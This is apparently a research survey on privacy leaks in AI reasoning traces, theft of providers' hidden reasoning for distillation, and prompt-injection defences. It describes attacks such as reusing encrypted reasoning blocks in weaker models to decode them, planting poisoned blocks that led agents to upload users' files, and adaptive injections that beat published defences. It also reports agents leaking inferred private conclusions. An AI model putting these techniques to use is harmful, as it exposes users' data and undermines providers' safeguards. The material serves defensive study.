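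Researchers disagree more about whether reasoning makes answers leak private data. *Loose Lips* (2026), which studied agents talking to each other, found that the reasoning versions of Qwen models leaked more than the non-reasoning versions, although one pair of small models showed that reasoning alone does not determine how much a model leaks. Otroshi Shahreza found that switching reasoning on cut answer leaks from 55 to 42 percent in Qwen3 8B but raised them from 69 to 79 percent in Apertus 8B. In both models, it raised the share of replies with a leak in either the trace or the answer.

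### Sensitive conclusions that no document contains

In the cases so far, the private data was already in the model's input, but an agent can also infer private information from individually harmless data. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an employee who asks an assistant to prepare a weekly expense report. The assistant finds a restaurant charge in the bank statement, a matching lunch in the calendar and a contact card that shows the guest recruits for a competitor. The search history includes a query about whether non-compete clauses are valid. The assistant concludes that the employee may be looking for another job and includes this in the report, which goes to the employee's manager. No attacker is involved, and no single tool returns the private information.

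The researchers built 1,000 tasks of this kind. Each task offered six tools and required two to five of them. The model could complete every task without stating the sensitive conclusion. In a revised version of the study, the researchers turned on built-in reasoning in four newer models (Qwen3-32B, GLM-5.1, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash) and collected 4,000 pairs of traces and answers, judging each trace and answer separately.

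| | Answer leaked | Answer did not leak |
|---|---|---|
| **Trace leaked** | 2,855 | 440 |
| **Trace did not leak** | 402 | 303 |

Checking only the answers or only the traces would miss many leaks. The trace stated the sensitive conclusion in 440 (59 percent) of the 743 runs with clean answers, and the answer leaked in 402 of the 705 runs with clean traces. DeepSeek-V4-Pro leaked in 90 percent of its traces and 79 percent of its answers, while Gemini 3.5 Flash leaked in 68 percent of its traces and 81 percent of its answers. The researchers could judge only the reasoning text that each provider returned, which may not be everything the model wrote.

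This sort of leak is also hard to filter. A program that searches for account numbers or names has nothing to match, because the leak is a sentence about somebody's plans or health. Restricting individual tools doesn't help much either, because each tool's result is harmless alone and necessary for the task. Across six models with reasoning switched off, answers leaked in 79 percent of tasks that required two tools and 93 percent of those that required five. Switching reasoning on reduced answer leaks from 89 to 81 percent in the four models the researchers tested both ways.

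The rates are high partly because Qiao and colleagues designed every task so that a model could infer the conclusion. Most office requests are not like this, and the researchers say their results do not estimate how often such leaks happen in practice. Other language models judged what counted as a leak. Human reviewers checked a 30 percent sample and agreed with them about 90 percent of the time. The table is more useful for comparing traces with answers, because the same judges applied the same standard to both.

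An answer can reveal what is in the trace without stating it. Otroshi Shahreza had users ask whether another person had a mental-health diagnosis on file. With reasoning on, Qwen3 32B refused to answer for 75 percent of the people who had a psychiatric diagnosis but for only 25 percent of those who didn't. For most of the other people without a diagnosis, it answered with a plain "no". The model looked up the diagnosis in its trace before deciding whether to refuse. A user who noticed the pattern could treat a refusal as a probable yes, and a filter applied to the refusal would not flag it.

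### Results on newer models

Green and colleagues tested models released in 2024 and 2025, and Ahrend and colleagues tested a similar generation, including o3, Llama 3.3 and a version of DeepSeek-R1. Developers have since replaced most of these models, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about products sold today. Qiao and colleagues' four models are mostly newer, and their traces still leaked in 68 to 90 percent of runs, though on a much harder kind of task.

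Otroshi Shahreza's November 2026 study is closer to Green and colleagues' original question. It tested assistants for services such as a hospital portal, a tax office and a company's personnel department. Each system prompt contained three invented records and a rule that the logged-in user could see only their own. The user asked for someone else's data in ordinary language, with no injection or jailbreak. The models included Apertus 1.5, Google's Gemma 4, and the somewhat older Qwen3 and Olmo 3.

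Protected data appeared in the trace but not in the answer in 3 to 49 percent of complete replies, depending on the model. Olmo 3.1 32B Think had the highest rate, though it almost never leaked data in its answers. A low rate does not necessarily mean that a model leaks little. Apertus 8B had a trace-only rate of just 7 percent, mainly because it also leaked data in 79 percent of its answers.

Gemma 4 31B did best, at 3 percent, and its answers leaked almost nothing. But when users asked it to confirm a detail of somebody's record with a yes or no, the record appeared in 36 percent of its traces, compared with 58 to 87 percent for the other models. Models also sometimes copied records unrelated to the request. When asked about a form's deadline, Olmo 3 7B Think included part of someone else's record in its reply in 32 percent of cases, while the other models did so in 7 percent or fewer.

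Otroshi Shahreza also tested an extra instruction not to repeat personal data in the reasoning. It made no significant improvement in any model, and in Olmo 3 7B Think the trace-only rate rose from 13 to 17 percent. The weakness that Green and colleagues found in 2025 therefore persists in at least some later models.

Anyone can download these models, so researchers can read the complete trace. The models were also tested without the access controls of a finished product, which might never have loaded the other people's records. The same caveat applies to Balashov and colleagues' simulated assistant.

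## How hidden reasoning is taken from model providers, and what they changed

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not let customers read the raw reasoning traces of the models they host. This is partly for privacy, because a trace may contain a password or account number that the answer leaves out. A trace may also contain dangerous information that developers train models to keep out of their answers. Panfilov and colleagues note that applying the same training to the reasoning could make it less useful for spotting misbehaviour. In one test, they asked Claude Opus 4.8 about cars that are easy to steal. The answer advised manufacturers on making cars more secure, while the hidden trace went through the weaknesses of particular makes.

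Providers worry most, though, that competitors will use the traces to copy their models.

### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an industry group's brief, calls the original model the teacher and the new one the student. The student learns to reproduce the teacher's text and acquires some of its skills, which costs much less than developing them from scratch. Many companies do this openly. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, cites Black Forest Labs, which distilled its premium image generator into smaller models that anyone can download.

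Adversarial distillation is distillation without the provider's permission. Anthropic objects in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that developers have released distilled models without comparable safeguards, so a copy might help with a cyberattack when the original would refuse. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to object, because the copies compete with its products.

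Traces are valuable for distillation because they show the student how the teacher solved a problem as well as what it concluded. In Anthropic's test on the SWE-bench Verified software benchmark, a student trained on full traces from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4 percent, and one trained on summaries of the traces scored 71.8 percent (许, 2026, *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*).

### Encrypted reasoning blocks

Storing every trace between requests takes space and complicates a provider's service. Many providers therefore send each trace to the customer's software as an encrypted block, which the software stores and returns with the next request.

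A block contains the encrypted trace, a header that may name the model and the key, and an authentication tag. Encryption stops customers from reading the trace. The provider computes the tag from the block's contents using a secret key, so if anyone changes the block, the tag no longer matches and the provider can reject the block. This stops customers from rewriting the trace to steer the model. The provider has to store only the key, however many conversations its customers have.

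### Blocks that worked in any conversation

The tag proves that the provider made the block and that nobody has altered it, but not that the block belongs to the conversation it arrives in. In May 2026 Matthew Green, a cryptographer who was not involved in *Leaky Thoughts*, reported to the providers that customers could reuse blocks out of order and in other conversations. Green says the providers did not acknowledge any security implications.

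Panfilov and colleagues tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in early July and published their results in August. Each provider seemed to use a single key for all its blocks. A block from one session worked in other sessions and other customers' accounts, and often in other models from the same provider. Some models were more restricted. For example, only Claude Fable 5 could read Fable 5's reasoning, and only models in the GPT-5.6 series could read reasoning from that series.

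This flexibility let customers switch to a cheaper model halfway through a task without losing the reasoning so far. But it also made a trace only as safe as the least protected model that could read it. Providers had trained their strongest models to refuse requests for their hidden reasoning, but their cheaper models often had weaker protection. When the researchers sent a strong model's block to a weaker model, the provider decrypted the block, and they could get the weaker model to write out its contents.

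The provider's servers used their own key on behalf of whoever sent the block, much as Hardy's compiler used its own permissions on behalf of any user. Nobody therefore had to break the encryption or persuade the stronger model to disobey. Panfilov and colleagues estimated that decoding 10,000 traces would cost only about $720.

### Secrets in published sessions

Because blocks worked across accounts, people who had shared their sessions online were exposed too. Developers publish agent sessions so that others can study or reproduce the results, and these sessions often include the encrypted blocks. Panfilov and colleagues collected 6,708 of them from GitHub and Hugging Face, which are sites for sharing code, models and data. They decoded 315,320 blocks and recovered 367 items of personal data and 182 credentials, such as passwords and the keys that give software access to a service.

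Only 0.3 percent of the blocks contained anything private, but because a session can contain many blocks, 4.9 percent of sessions had at least one leak. Much of the personal data belonged to invented people, because some sessions came from benchmarks that give an agent a fictional user. The credentials are more worrying, since sessions from real users contained 62 distinct API keys and 33 passwords. A language model classified what was private, so the totals may include some mistakes.

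Developers could remove a password from the visible text but not from a block, because they could not read the block. In a wider count that included a third category of sensitive items, the researchers found 704 items in the reasoning from real users' sessions, 64 of which appeared nowhere in the visible conversation. Asking an agent to anonymise a conversation could itself cause a leak, because the model often listed the sensitive values in its reasoning while working out what to remove.

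This search covered only sessions that people had chosen to publish. Private logs probably contain more secrets, as Panfilov and colleagues suggest, but a thief would first have to obtain them.

### Injections inside a block

The same flaw allowed prompt injection that people could not see. An attacker could get a model to reason about a malicious instruction, save the resulting block and place it in a session that someone else would continue. The authentication tag would be valid because the provider's own model had written the reasoning.

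In one demonstration, the researchers added a block containing an instruction to back up presentations to an outside server to a conversation with GPT-5.6 Sol. When they asked for a script to edit a slide, the model wrote one that also uploaded the presentation. In another test, Claude Opus 4.7 continued a long research task from a session containing a poisoned block and uploaded its notes to the researchers' server after every change.

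This injection arrives as the model's own earlier reasoning, which the model has more reason to trust than the emails and web pages that carry ordinary indirect injections. A filter can inspect those emails and pages, but one that reads only visible text will miss the injected reasoning. The attack requires the victim to continue a session that the attacker has supplied or altered, so someone who can only email Ruth could not carry it out this way.

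### Checking the recovered text

A weaker model asked to copy out hidden reasoning might instead generate plausible text. Panfilov and colleagues had no originals to check against, so they compared the length of the recovered text with the number of reasoning tokens the provider reported. They assumed that the reported counts were exact because customers pay by the token. They tested 120 programming problems, measuring the recovered text in the original model's tokens, and the two numbers were close for most problems.

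The matching lengths are good evidence that the recovered text is not a short summary or an invention of arbitrary length. They do not prove that every word is right, since a paraphrase could be as long as the original. The recovered credentials that did not appear in the visible conversations are further evidence that the models were copying real traces, because a model is unlikely to guess a working key. The researchers accept that they could not verify every recovered token.

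A competitor can still train on a reasoning trace with a few altered words, but a password with one wrong character is useless.

### The July 2026 campaign

Others were already extracting reasoning in a similar way before Panfilov and colleagues published their study. On 30 September, OpenAI disclosed an operation that had begun in the first week of July, in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. In *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, Johnson (2026) reports that the operators copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation and asked the model to write it out in another. On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI saw about 16,000 prompts of this kind from 4,000 users. OpenAI says it fully stopped the campaign on 28 July, by which time it had identified 15,000 suspicious users.

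The 16,000 prompts were attempts, so the number of stolen traces may have been much smaller. OpenAI adds that the operators did not break its encryption or gain direct access to stored user conversations.

OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people associated with Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models. It was unsure whether the rest was connected. Johnson points out that OpenAI published no technical evidence for the attribution and declined to give more information "for security reasons". Johnson asked Moonshot for comment, but the article contains no reply.

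Outsiders therefore have little basis for judging the attribution. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, which accused DeepSeek and other laboratories earlier in 2026, at least listed the kinds of evidence behind its conclusions, including IP addresses, request metadata and reports from industry partners. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese companies. It names six companies, including Moonshot, and lists the extraction of reasoning among the more advanced tactics. The advisory makes OpenAI's account more plausible, but a general pattern of behaviour can't show who controlled the accounts in July.

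Panfilov and colleagues found a different kind of clue in what they describe as an exploratory analysis. When they gave Moonshot's Kimi K3 a short piece of Claude's hidden reasoning to continue, its answers became much more like Claude's, and some were almost identical. Kimi might respond this way because it learned from Claude's hidden reasoning or from Claude's visible answers, many of which are public. The test also concerned Anthropic's model, while the July campaign targeted OpenAI's.

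### Tying a block to its conversation

Panfilov and colleagues proposed two ways to fix the design. A provider could keep the traces on its own servers and give the customer only a random reference number, which would leave nothing to decrypt but would require more storage. Or it could keep sending blocks but use the customer's identity and the preceding conversation when calculating the authentication tag. If someone moved a block to another conversation, the tag would no longer match.

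All three providers acknowledged the report, and the researchers could not repeat their attack afterwards. However, those first repairs were incomplete. *Stealing OpenAI Reasoning Traces via Compaction Smuggling* (Becker, 2026) describes another way to obtain OpenAI's hidden reasoning. The security company Xint discovered the flaw in August, and OpenAI fixed it on 23 October.

OpenAI went further with GPT-6.2, released in November. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), explains that each piece of reasoning is now tied to the conversation that produced it. If any part of the conversation changes, OpenAI discards the reasoning that came after that part. Older models with weaker protection can no longer read newer models' reasoning.

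Anthropic made similar changes. API accounts created after 31 August 2026 cannot edit the conversation history of Claude Fable 5.1 or Claude Opus 5.5. 许 reports that only the organisation that made a request can use the resulting reasoning from Claude Sonnet 5.5.

These rules can inconvenience honest developers, who often shorten long conversations by replacing old messages with a summary or trimming the results of tool calls. With GPT-6.2, such edits make the model lose its later reasoning and work things out again, which takes longer, costs more and may produce a worse answer. OpenAI advises developers to add to the history without rewriting it, and offers a tool for shortening conversations.

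Binding may also protect privacy. Otroshi Shahreza found that a model could repeat someone's record from an old trace after the record was no longer in the system prompt. If changing the prompt also discards the later reasoning, the copy in the trace should disappear too.

### Training, classifiers and account bans

Binding can't stop a model from revealing its reasoning in the conversation the reasoning belongs to, so OpenAI also trains its models to recognise and refuse attempts to extract their reasoning. 日本時事新聞 reports that the training uses attacks that succeeded, along with ordinary requests for an explanation, which the model should still answer. For example, if a student asks how the model solved an equation, it should give the steps.

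Classifiers also inspect incoming requests for extraction attempts. Another set inspects the model's output, including the text it passes to its tools, for leaked reasoning. If that text went unchecked, an agent could leave its reasoning out of the answer on the screen but put it into a search query or a file.

Anthropic uses a two-stage classifier and, according to 许, puts its false positive rate below 0.1 percent. The classifier could still wrongly block up to 1,000 of every million harmless requests. Since 24 September, Anthropic has also charged for requests that its safeguards block, provided the safeguard's false positive rate is below 0.1 percent. The charge makes repeated attempts more expensive for attackers, but a customer whose harmless request is blocked also pays.

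A single request may look harmless even when it belongs to a suspicious pattern of thousands, so OpenAI and Anthropic look for groups of accounts that behave alike. OpenAI takes action against several thousand to tens of thousands of accounts a week and shares what it learns about attackers' methods with other providers. Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some of them less than two hours after an attack began. It says that turning away distillers has cost it meaningful revenue.

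Anthropic reports early evidence that its measures have cut the amount of data distillers obtain by around 90 to 99 percent. The estimate is valuable because it comes from real use, but Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects. If some attackers have found a method it doesn't recognise, the true reduction is smaller.

### OpenAI's test results

On 20 November 2026, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* set out the company's defences and how it measures them. In an internal test, six AI models acted as attackers. 日本時事新聞 reports that they had only the information available to an outside user and adapted their attacks to the target's responses. The test covered attempts to extract reasoning from earlier requests and from the current one.

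| Reasoning the attacker wanted | GPT-6 Astra with its original defences | GPT-6.2 Astra with updated defences |
|---|---|---|
| From an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| From the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

The figures are average attack success rates across the six attackers. GPT-6 Astra came out in September, so the improvement took about two months. Reasoning from earlier requests used to be easier to extract than reasoning about the current request, and is now harder. Binding may explain part of this change, since it protects old reasoning that someone tries to reuse, while protecting reasoning about the current request depends more on training and classifiers.

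OpenAI changed the model and the defences at the same time, so the test cannot show how much each measure contributed. OpenAI also did not publish a false positive rate. That rate matters because a model could do well on this test by refusing every request for an explanation, which would make it much less useful.

The remaining risk depends on what the attacker wants. OpenAI counted 16,000 attempts over two days in July. That many attempts would yield about 8,640 traces at a success rate of 54 percent, and about 32 at 0.2 percent. Thirty-two traces are too few to be of much use for distillation. But someone who wants the contents of one particular trace needs to succeed only once. If attempts were independent, about 350 of them would give an even chance of success at 0.2 percent. Account bans help here because they limit how long an attacker can keep trying.

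### Copying without the exact trace

Even a perfect defence of the raw trace might not prevent copying. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) studied what a competitor could do with the summaries and answers that providers show to customers. They had a weak model expand these into a longer version of the reasoning, which only had to be useful for training, even if it differed from the hidden trace.

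The researchers first used a teacher model whose full traces they could read, and trained two copies of a small Llama model on mathematics, one using the real traces and the other using the reconstructions. After this distillation, the student trained on the real traces performed better. The researchers then trained both students with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training makes its successful approaches more likely. Afterward, the two performed essentially the same on the two harder test sets.

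The order of training helps explain this. Distillation mainly increased the range of problems the student could solve at least once in many attempts. Reinforcement learning then made it solve them more reliably. An approximate trace can therefore be enough if it helps the student solve a problem occasionally, because reinforcement learning can build on that success.

Javaheri and colleagues repeated the experiment with summaries from Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6. For the Claude and GPT models, they could also compare with full traces, and the students again performed similarly after reinforcement learning. The students had at most 3 billion parameters, far fewer than a leading model, and the tests covered only mathematics. The result may not hold for a large model learning to do long programming tasks.

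In an experiment closer to that case, described in its November publication, OpenAI trained two copies of a model on programming and defensive security work by a teacher at the level of Astra, one using summaries and the other using full traces. Both then received a small amount of reinforcement learning. 日本時事新聞 gives their scores on two cybersecurity tests at the maximum reasoning length.

| Test | Stage of training | Summaries | Full traces |
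|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | After distillation | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench | After reinforcement learning | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| SEC-bench Pro | After distillation | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro | After reinforcement learning | 30.6% | 38.4% |

The student trained on full traces still did better than the one trained on summaries after reinforcement learning. The gap widened on ExploitBench from 6.4 to 9.8 percentage points and narrowed on SEC-bench Pro from 11.8 to 7.8. But when the students had much less room to reason, the one trained on summaries did better on ExploitBench, scoring 18.0 percent against 13.6 percent.

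The two studies don't directly contradict each other. OpenAI's student model learned from the summaries themselves, while Javaheri and colleagues first expanded theirs into something resembling a full trace. OpenAI also used only light reinforcement learning, and a determined competitor would probably use more. Its experiment shows that raw traces are worth protecting, but it does not test the best use a competitor could make of the summaries. The providers' fixes have made exact traces much harder to steal, which probably makes copying slower and more expensive without preventing it.

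The benefit for privacy is clearer, because an approximate trace won't contain a password that the summary left out, even though it may teach a student model how to solve an equation.

Javaheri and colleagues doubt that any check on individual responses can prevent distillation, because a researcher and a copier may ask for the same proof. They see more promise in defences that analyse many requests together, although attackers can spread their requests over many accounts. They also support restrictions on particular subjects. For example, Anthropic's limits on cybersecurity questions to Claude Fable 5 reportedly defeated a rival's attempt to copy its skills in that field.

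Hiding traces also makes it harder for the customers who pay for them to notice when an agent is misbehaving. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, argues that an agent's reasoning often gives the first sign that it is going wrong, and that seeing it can let someone stop the agent before it does damage. A summary preserves some of that warning. Providers could make copying harder still by withholding summaries too, but Calder's staff would then be less likely to notice that their assistant had begun to follow a stranger's instructions.

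## Filters and model training against injected instructions

Calder can try to stop a stranger's instructions before the assistant's model reads them, by filtering incoming emails and passing on only those that look clean. The company that trains the model can also teach it to ignore instructions inside an email. Neither approach restricts what the assistant may do, so both are easy to add to a working product. But both depend on telling an attack from ordinary text, and the attacker can choose wording that makes this difficult.

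### Pattern rules

A pattern rule checks text against a list of phrases or character patterns and reports whether anything matches. Rules take little compute, and staff can see exactly which phrase caused an alarm. However, rules miss attacks that match nothing on the list.

For *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications*, Gakh and Bahsi (2025) wrote 11,000 prompts, in 11 styles, that got an assistant built on GPT-3.5 to reveal its system prompt. They then ran the prompts through three open-source detection tools. The pattern rules in one tool, Vigil, caught 24.8 percent of the attacks, and those in another, Rebuff, caught 33 percent. Both sets of rules mainly target prompts that tell a model to disregard its earlier instructions, and both missed prompts that used the verb "disobey".

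Rules work better on a model's output, provided the deployer knows exactly which text must not be disclosed. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) put three secrets in a system prompt and had an attacking model try to extract them, revising its prompts after each round of ten. When a filter blocked every response containing text from the system prompt, nothing leaked in 15,000 attacks.

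That result is weaker than it looks because the researchers counted a leak only if a secret, the assistant's name or at least seven consecutive words of the prompt appeared unaltered in the response, and the filter searched for much the same thing. A secret with altered spelling could have passed the filter without counting as a leak. In EchoLeak, a link written in a different form got past Microsoft's link filter in this way. Most of the team behind the result also works for Swept AI, whose testing tools the paper recommends.

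### Classifiers that score text

Developers train classifiers on harmless texts and known attacks. A classifier gives each text a score between 0 and 1, and the deployer's software flags any text that scores above a chosen threshold. Raising the threshold leads to fewer false alarms but more missed attacks.

Vigil and the third tool, LLM Guard, use the same classifier with different thresholds, so Gakh and Bahsi's results show that a higher threshold flags fewer harmless prompts but misses more attacks. At LLM Guard's threshold of 0.92, the classifier caught 99.9 percent of the attacks but also flagged 12.7 percent of 1,000 harmless prompts. In Vigil, it caught 98.6 percent of the attacks and flagged 5.0 percent of the harmless prompts at a threshold of 0.98, and caught 96.8 percent and flagged 1.4 percent at 0.999.

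Vigil and Rebuff compare each new prompt with a stored collection of known attacks and flag close matches. This works well against repeated attacks, but Vigil's detection rate for plain requests for the system prompt fell from 86 to 56 percent when researchers replaced some letters with lookalikes. Rebuff had a similar weakness until the researchers added such prompts to its collection, which raised its detection rate for that style from 72 to nearly 100 percent.

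Rebuff also asks a general-purpose language model to rate each prompt. When GPT-3.5 did the rating, it flagged half of the harmless prompts. GPT-4o flagged 2.1 percent of them and caught 86.8 percent of the attacks. However, the rating model reads the attacker's text, so it is also vulnerable to injected instructions. Gakh and Bahsi got both models to rate an attack as harmless.

Both tools can also place a random string, called a canary word, in the system prompt and raise an alarm if it appears in a response. This check caught almost no attacks as supplied. After the researchers told the model when to repeat the string, Rebuff's version caught 41 to 94 percent of attacks, depending on the attack style.

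| Tool | What triggers an alarm | Attacks caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Guard | Its one classifier | 99.9% | 12.7% |
| Rebuff, with the researchers' repairs | Any one of four checks | 98.1% | 3.4% |
| Vigil | Classifier and similarity check together, or a pattern rule or canary word alone | 83.8% | 0.0% |
| The researchers' own mix of checks | Any of three checks, or two language models together | 98.1% | 1.6% |

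These figures probably overstate how well the tools work, because the researchers chose several of the thresholds using the same prompts they tested on. Every attack was also a direct request for the system prompt, so the results are weak evidence of how the tools would handle emails like the one in EchoLeak, which read like office mail and got past Microsoft's classifier.

A classifier that scores one message at a time will also miss an attack spread over several messages. AdvGuard, a detector built by Nayan and colleagues, links each question in a conversation to the most similar earlier one and classifies the pattern of links. It caught 91 to 100 percent of attempts to extract a system prompt and flagged at most 3.4 percent of harmless traffic. It checks only what users type, so it can't detect instructions that arrive in a document.

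Other classifiers use the model's internal activity. *ControlNet* (Yao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) used it to detect malicious questions to a document-search system. Given one malicious and one harmless question, the detector would score the malicious one higher at least 90 percent of the time. This method requires access to the model's internals, which customers of OpenAI or Anthropic don't have.

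### Removing instructions from retrieved text

When a classifier flags Norvik's email, Calder loses the whole email, including the invoice. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces a model that instead rewrites retrieved text without the injected part. It takes the user's request and the retrieved text as input and outputs a cleaned copy of the text for the assistant's model.

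DataFilter needs the user's request because a lot of harmless text contains instructions. One of the researchers' test emails, for example, was a to-do list for the week. An early version that wasn't given the request stopped every attack in one benchmark, but only by deleting anything that looked like an instruction.

For training, the researchers took about 19,000 requests with accompanying texts from a public dataset. They inserted an instruction from a different example at the start, end or somewhere in the middle of each text, and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to reproduce the original. They also included untouched texts so that the model would learn to copy these in full. Early versions sometimes removed an injection and then made up a continuation of the text, which the researchers corrected by training on texts that broke off abruptly.

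DataFilter reduced the average attack success rate across three benchmarks from over 40 percent to about 2 percent. The researchers also tested whether it made agents less useful, using AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent carries out 97 tasks with tools such as email. When not under attack, a GPT-4o agent completed 81.4 percent of the tasks without DataFilter and 79.4 percent with it. This difference of about two tasks could be chance, since GPT-4o's answers vary from run to run. The filter added about a twentieth of a cent and half a second per task.

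A filter that rewrites text can make mistakes that nobody notices. If it deleted a line from Norvik's invoice, nothing would alert the assistant or Ruth. The filter also works poorly when the user's request is very long, so developers may have to extract a short version for it.

### Marking outside text

A deployer can leave the retrieved text unchanged and mark where it begins and ends. In one version, Spotlighting, the deployer's software puts special characters around each tool result and tells the model not to follow instructions between them. In another, sandwiching, the software repeats the user's request after the result, so the request is the last thing the model reads.

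Marking untrusted text adds almost no overhead. In Wang and colleagues' tests, Spotlighting reduced the success of AgentDojo's strongest fixed attacks by about a quarter. Sandwiching reduced it by about half and helped the agent complete slightly more tasks. But the marks are only more tokens in the same sequence, and the model can still follow instructions placed between them. Repeating the user's request, as sandwiching does, also does little against an injection written to look like a necessary step in fulfilling that request.

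### Training a model to rank its sources

Providers can train a model to respect the ranking of roles, which puts tool results last. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 Turbo this way in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024).

The researchers trained the model to follow lower-ranked instructions that fit with the higher-ranked ones and to ignore those that don't. To teach it to follow compatible instructions, they split requests such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish" into parts, placed the parts at different ranks, and trained the model to respond as if it had received the whole request. To teach it to ignore the others, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen them. They treated every instruction on a web page as one to ignore. The model's resistance to system-prompt extraction improved by 63 percent, but it also refused or ignored some harmless requests.

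*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent version of this training and states the rule exactly. The set of responses the model may give starts with every possible response. For each role, from highest to lowest, the set narrows to the responses that also satisfy that role's instructions. If no response in the set satisfies them, the set stays the same and the model ignores that role's conflicting instructions.

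Taken literally, this rule still lets some injections through. For example, an email might ask Ruth's assistant to copy another address into its reply. If neither Ruth nor Calder's developers have said anything about copying people in, the request doesn't conflict with their instructions, and the model may follow it.

Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5 mini on simple tasks, such as keeping a PIN secret, while another model kept writing new messages to make it fail. Short programs graded the answers instead of a judging model, which could itself be fooled. Averaged over 16 tests, the model followed the higher-ranked instruction 94.1 percent of the time after training, up from 84.1 percent. Against human testers who adapted their attacks, the rate rose from 63.8 to 88.2 percent, so about one attack in eight still worked. The model also became somewhat worse at ordinary conversation. Its answers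 beat those of an older OpenAI model 66 percent of the time, down from 71 percent before the training.

*Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that training is also limited by its small, fixed number of roles. At Calder, a stranger's email and the finance director's payment policy both reach the model as tool results, so they have the same rank.

### SecAlign

*SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) trains a model to ignore instructions in data altogether. Each training example is built from two ordinary ones. For instance, a question about dinosaurs is added to the text accompanying a request for a program that checks whether a number is prime, with the program as the good response and the answer about dinosaurs as the bad one. Both responses already exist in the dataset, so nobody has to write or label anything.

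An earlier method, StruQ, only made the good response more likely. That has little effect on the bad one, because a language model can produce an enormous number of different responses and the extra probability can come from any of them. SecAlign therefore also makes the bad response less likely. If *x* is the input with the injection, the simplest way to do this is to train the model to reduce

log *p*(bad | *x*) − log *p*(good | *x*)

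where *p* is the probability the model gives to each response. Training on this alone tends to produce incoherent text, so SecAlign compares the model with a copy from before the training, whose probabilities are *p*₀:

*m* = log [*p*(good | *x*) / *p*₀(good | *x*)] − log [*p*(bad | *x*) / *p*₀(bad | *x*)]

The quantity *m* measures how far training has moved the model towards the good response and away from the bad one. Training reduces the loss −log σ(β*m*), where σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls more slowly as *m* grows, which keeps the model from drifting too far from the original. The constant β, set to 0.1, controls how strongly this drift is limited.

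The researchers tested SecAlign against attacks optimised by computer with full access to the model. The strongest succeeded 89 and 97 percent of the time against two undefended models, 27 and 45 percent with StruQ, and 1 and 8 percent with SecAlign. The models' general usefulness did not fall. However, in most of these tests the attacker only had to make the model print one particular word, which is much simpler than getting an agent to send out a file.

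### What adaptive attackers achieved

Most developers of these defences tested them against fixed lists of known attacks or general-purpose attack programs. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tailored attacks to each of 12 published defences. These attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original publications had reported success rates near zero.

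Spotlighting and sandwiching let through as few as 1 percent of AgentDojo's fixed attacks but more than 95 percent of adaptive ones. For Meta-SecAlign, an improved version of SecAlign, the rate rose from 2 to 96 percent. StruQ failed in every case tested. Three of the four classifiers let through over 90 percent of adaptive attacks, and the fourth, PIGuard, let through 71 percent. Two of the 12 defences targeted jailbreaks, and they failed at least 98 percent of the time.

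Wang and colleagues used the same kind of attack on DataFilter and several alternatives. The table shows their AgentDojo results for fixed and adaptive attacks.

| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Success of the strongest fixed attack | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 42.5% | 100% |
| PromptGuard (classifier) | 71.1% | 35.7% | 94% |
| Spotlighting | 77.3% | 32.1% | 99% |
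| Sandwiching | 82.5% | 21.8% | 95% |
| PromptArmor (a large model finds the injection and software removes it) | 72.2% | 2.5% | 93% |
| DataFilter | 79.4% | 1.2% | 83% |

Testing a defence on a fixed list of attacks is misleading partly because developers often build the defence from similar examples. This matters less in most uses of machine learning, where new inputs resemble past ones, but attackers deliberately make theirs different. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) also found that adaptive attacks succeeded more often than fixed ones against every type of defence it tested.

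Short tests are similarly misleading. After 25 rounds, Deep and colleagues' attacker had extracted only fragments from most defences, so they let it continue. A combination of pattern rules and a classifier leaked the secrets at round 39, and written rules against revealing them failed at round 49. Marks around the user's text lasted until round 84, and a system prompt stating that it had top priority lasted until round 247. Security rules at both the start and the end of the prompt lasted longest, until round 277. In each case almost nothing leaked until a single round exposed nearly everything, so a tester who stopped just before that round would have had no warning.

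Adaptive tests can overstate the danger too. Nasr and colleagues gave their attacks plenty of computing power and, for the classifiers, reported the detector's score after every attempt. Someone who emails Ruth doesn't get that feedback, but may be able to buy the same product and practise on it. Human attackers also needed less help. In a competition the team ran, more than 500 entrants together succeeded in all of a selected set of scenarios, while the automated search succeeded in 69 percent.

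### A later defence under the same attack

*SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tries to fix two weaknesses in SecAlign, which had the same lead researcher. First, SecAlign keeps the model close to an earlier copy of itself, but that copy obeys injections. SecPO instead takes *p*₀ from the copy's behaviour on the same text without the injection. Second, SecAlign trains on simple, prewritten attacks, while SecPO uses an attacking model that makes 240 attempts to find a good injection for each training example.

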